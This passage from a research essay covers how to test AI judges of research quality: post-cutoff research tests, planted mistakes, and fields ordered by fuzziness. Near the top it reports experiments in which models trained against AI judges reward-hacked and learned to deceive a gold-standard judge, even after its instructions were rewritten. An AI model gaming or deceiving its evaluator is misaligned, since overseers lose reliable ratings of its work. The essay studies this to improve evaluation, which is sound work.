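| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned only from rewards | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | High ratings from the gold standard |
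| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | High ratings from the gold standard |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one of the lowest-scoring judges led to high ratings from the gold standard. Someone choosing between them by test score could easily have picked the wrong one. Whether the small judge had learned to reason as the gold standard did mattered more than its score.

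The high ratings were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained models had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge instead of giving better answers. The judge still missed this after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, also did extremely well on a public creative writing test with a different AI judge, GPT-4.1, so adding a second AI judge might not have exposed the problem.

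The researchers who fine-tuned a judge on LMCA want to use such judges as rewards, and expect reward hacking to be a major difficulty. Selecting only the work a judge ranks highest can cause a milder version of the problem, even if nobody trained a model to score well with that judge. If a funder has a judge rank thousands of AI-written proposals and reads only the top ten, the judge's mistakes will be overrepresented among those ten.

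Proxy domains are useful here because they have labels. A tester could train a small model to write proofs that the judge approves, and have experts check a sample of the approved proofs throughout training. If the share of correct proofs falls while the judge's ratings rise, the judge is unsafe to use as a reward. If the share holds steady, the judge has withstood that amount of training in mathematics. It could still fail under longer training, or in a field where nobody can check the work it approves.

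### Research finished after a model's training

A test is better if judges who lack the relevant skill seldom pass it. If the tester in the earlier example could cut those judges' pass rate from 60% to 30% without failing more good judges, a pass would raise the funder's estimate from 30% to 56% instead of to 39%.

One way to do this is to use research that was not public when the model's training data ended, as Bowkis and colleagues recommend. They suggest giving an AI system the meeting notes, code and drafts from a real project up to some point, then comparing how well it and human researchers continue the project. A research judge could take a similar test. It would be shown the project when the team had to choose between several directions, and the tester would compare its choice with what the team later found. This is closer to real research than comparing two abstracts, although no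 one knows what the team would have found in the directions it didn't try.

*IdeaTaste (2026)* is a large-scale example of such a test. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff, and the researchers compared these with 2026 papers from the same fields. The models chose much the same problems and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on likelihood of success.

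A match with what the field did next is a doubtful label of quality for conceptual work, because a field can pursue a bad idea for years. Blind expert review gives a second opinion on proposals that nobody pursued. In *IdeaTaste*, proposals that no human paper resembled got the worst reviews, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. But the reviewers came from the research communities that had not pursued these proposals, and might have undervalued unfamiliar ideas for the same reasons.

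For conceptual alignment work, the best labels may come from older arguments that have since become testable, such as early claims about deceptive models. Current models were trained on both the arguments and the later experiments, so a tester would need a model trained only on text from before the experiments. Carlsmith notes that this is much more expensive than waiting for new events. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, which leaves more finished research to test them on. But a weak model may lack the judgment that the tester wants to study.

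### Tasks that experts can check and novices can't

Another design recreates the situation people will face with advanced AI, where they can't check a judge's verdicts themselves. Specialists grade the work, and the tester sees whether non-specialists reach the right answer with the judge's help. The tester should include cases where the judge is wrong, since non-specialists who accept every verdict will look successful whenever the judge is right.

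Carlsmith proposes several tests for conceptual subjects. Researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and see whether AI assistance helps them. They could have one AI system argue for the true answer and another for a false one, and see which side convinces a person who starts out ignorant. Or they could build a simulated society, ask for predictions of what will happen in it or how a policy will affect it, and then run the simulation to check the predictions.

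Planted mistakes give the tester reliable labels in a subject that has few. But they are limited to mistakes someone could invent, and the edits may leave traces, as may have happened with the altered abstracts in BrainBench. A tester could reduce these problems by also using published arguments whose authors later accepted an objection, and could include sound arguments to measure false alarms. The test would still miss errors that no current specialist would recognize, which might be the ones that matter most in alignment.

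### Fields in order of fuzziness

A third design measures how a judge's accuracy changes as the questions get fuzzier. Carlsmith describes a version with three levels of physics problems of increasing difficulty, of which people can check only the first two. Researchers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3. For research judges, the levels could be formal mathematics, written proofs, decision theory problems with agreed answers, conceptual arguments on which experts mostly agree, and finally conceptual arguments on which they disagree.

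The tests by Cooper and colleagues already cover part of this range. In their results so far, success has been higher on questions with an answer key than on questions without one, even within conceptual subjects.

The pattern across levels is more informative than the average. Consider two invented judges:

| Pairwise accuracy | Formal mathematics | Written proofs | Decision theory | Conceptual arguments |
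|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Judge B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 62% |

Judges A and B both average 87.5%, and B scores higher in every field with a firm answer key. A tester who had stopped testing at decision theory would have chosen B, but A is the safer choice for conceptual work.

Labels also get noisier as questions get fuzzier, which can make a judge seem less skilled than it is. If only 80% of the labels for conceptual arguments are right, judge A could be right about every argument, while judge B would be right about 70% of them. The tester therefore has to measure how often a perfect judge would agree with the labels at each level of fuzziness before deciding how fast a judge's skill declines.

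To make the test stricter, the tester could write down predictions of many judges' results at each level, using only their results from the crisper levels. If the predictions hold at every step, including the step to expert-rated arguments, that is some evidence that they will hold one step further. This would be a start on the first approach Bowkis and colleagues describe, learning to predict when a skill carries over. The last step, to conceptual alignment research, would still be unmeasured, so the levels need to include questions as close to that research as experts can reliably label.
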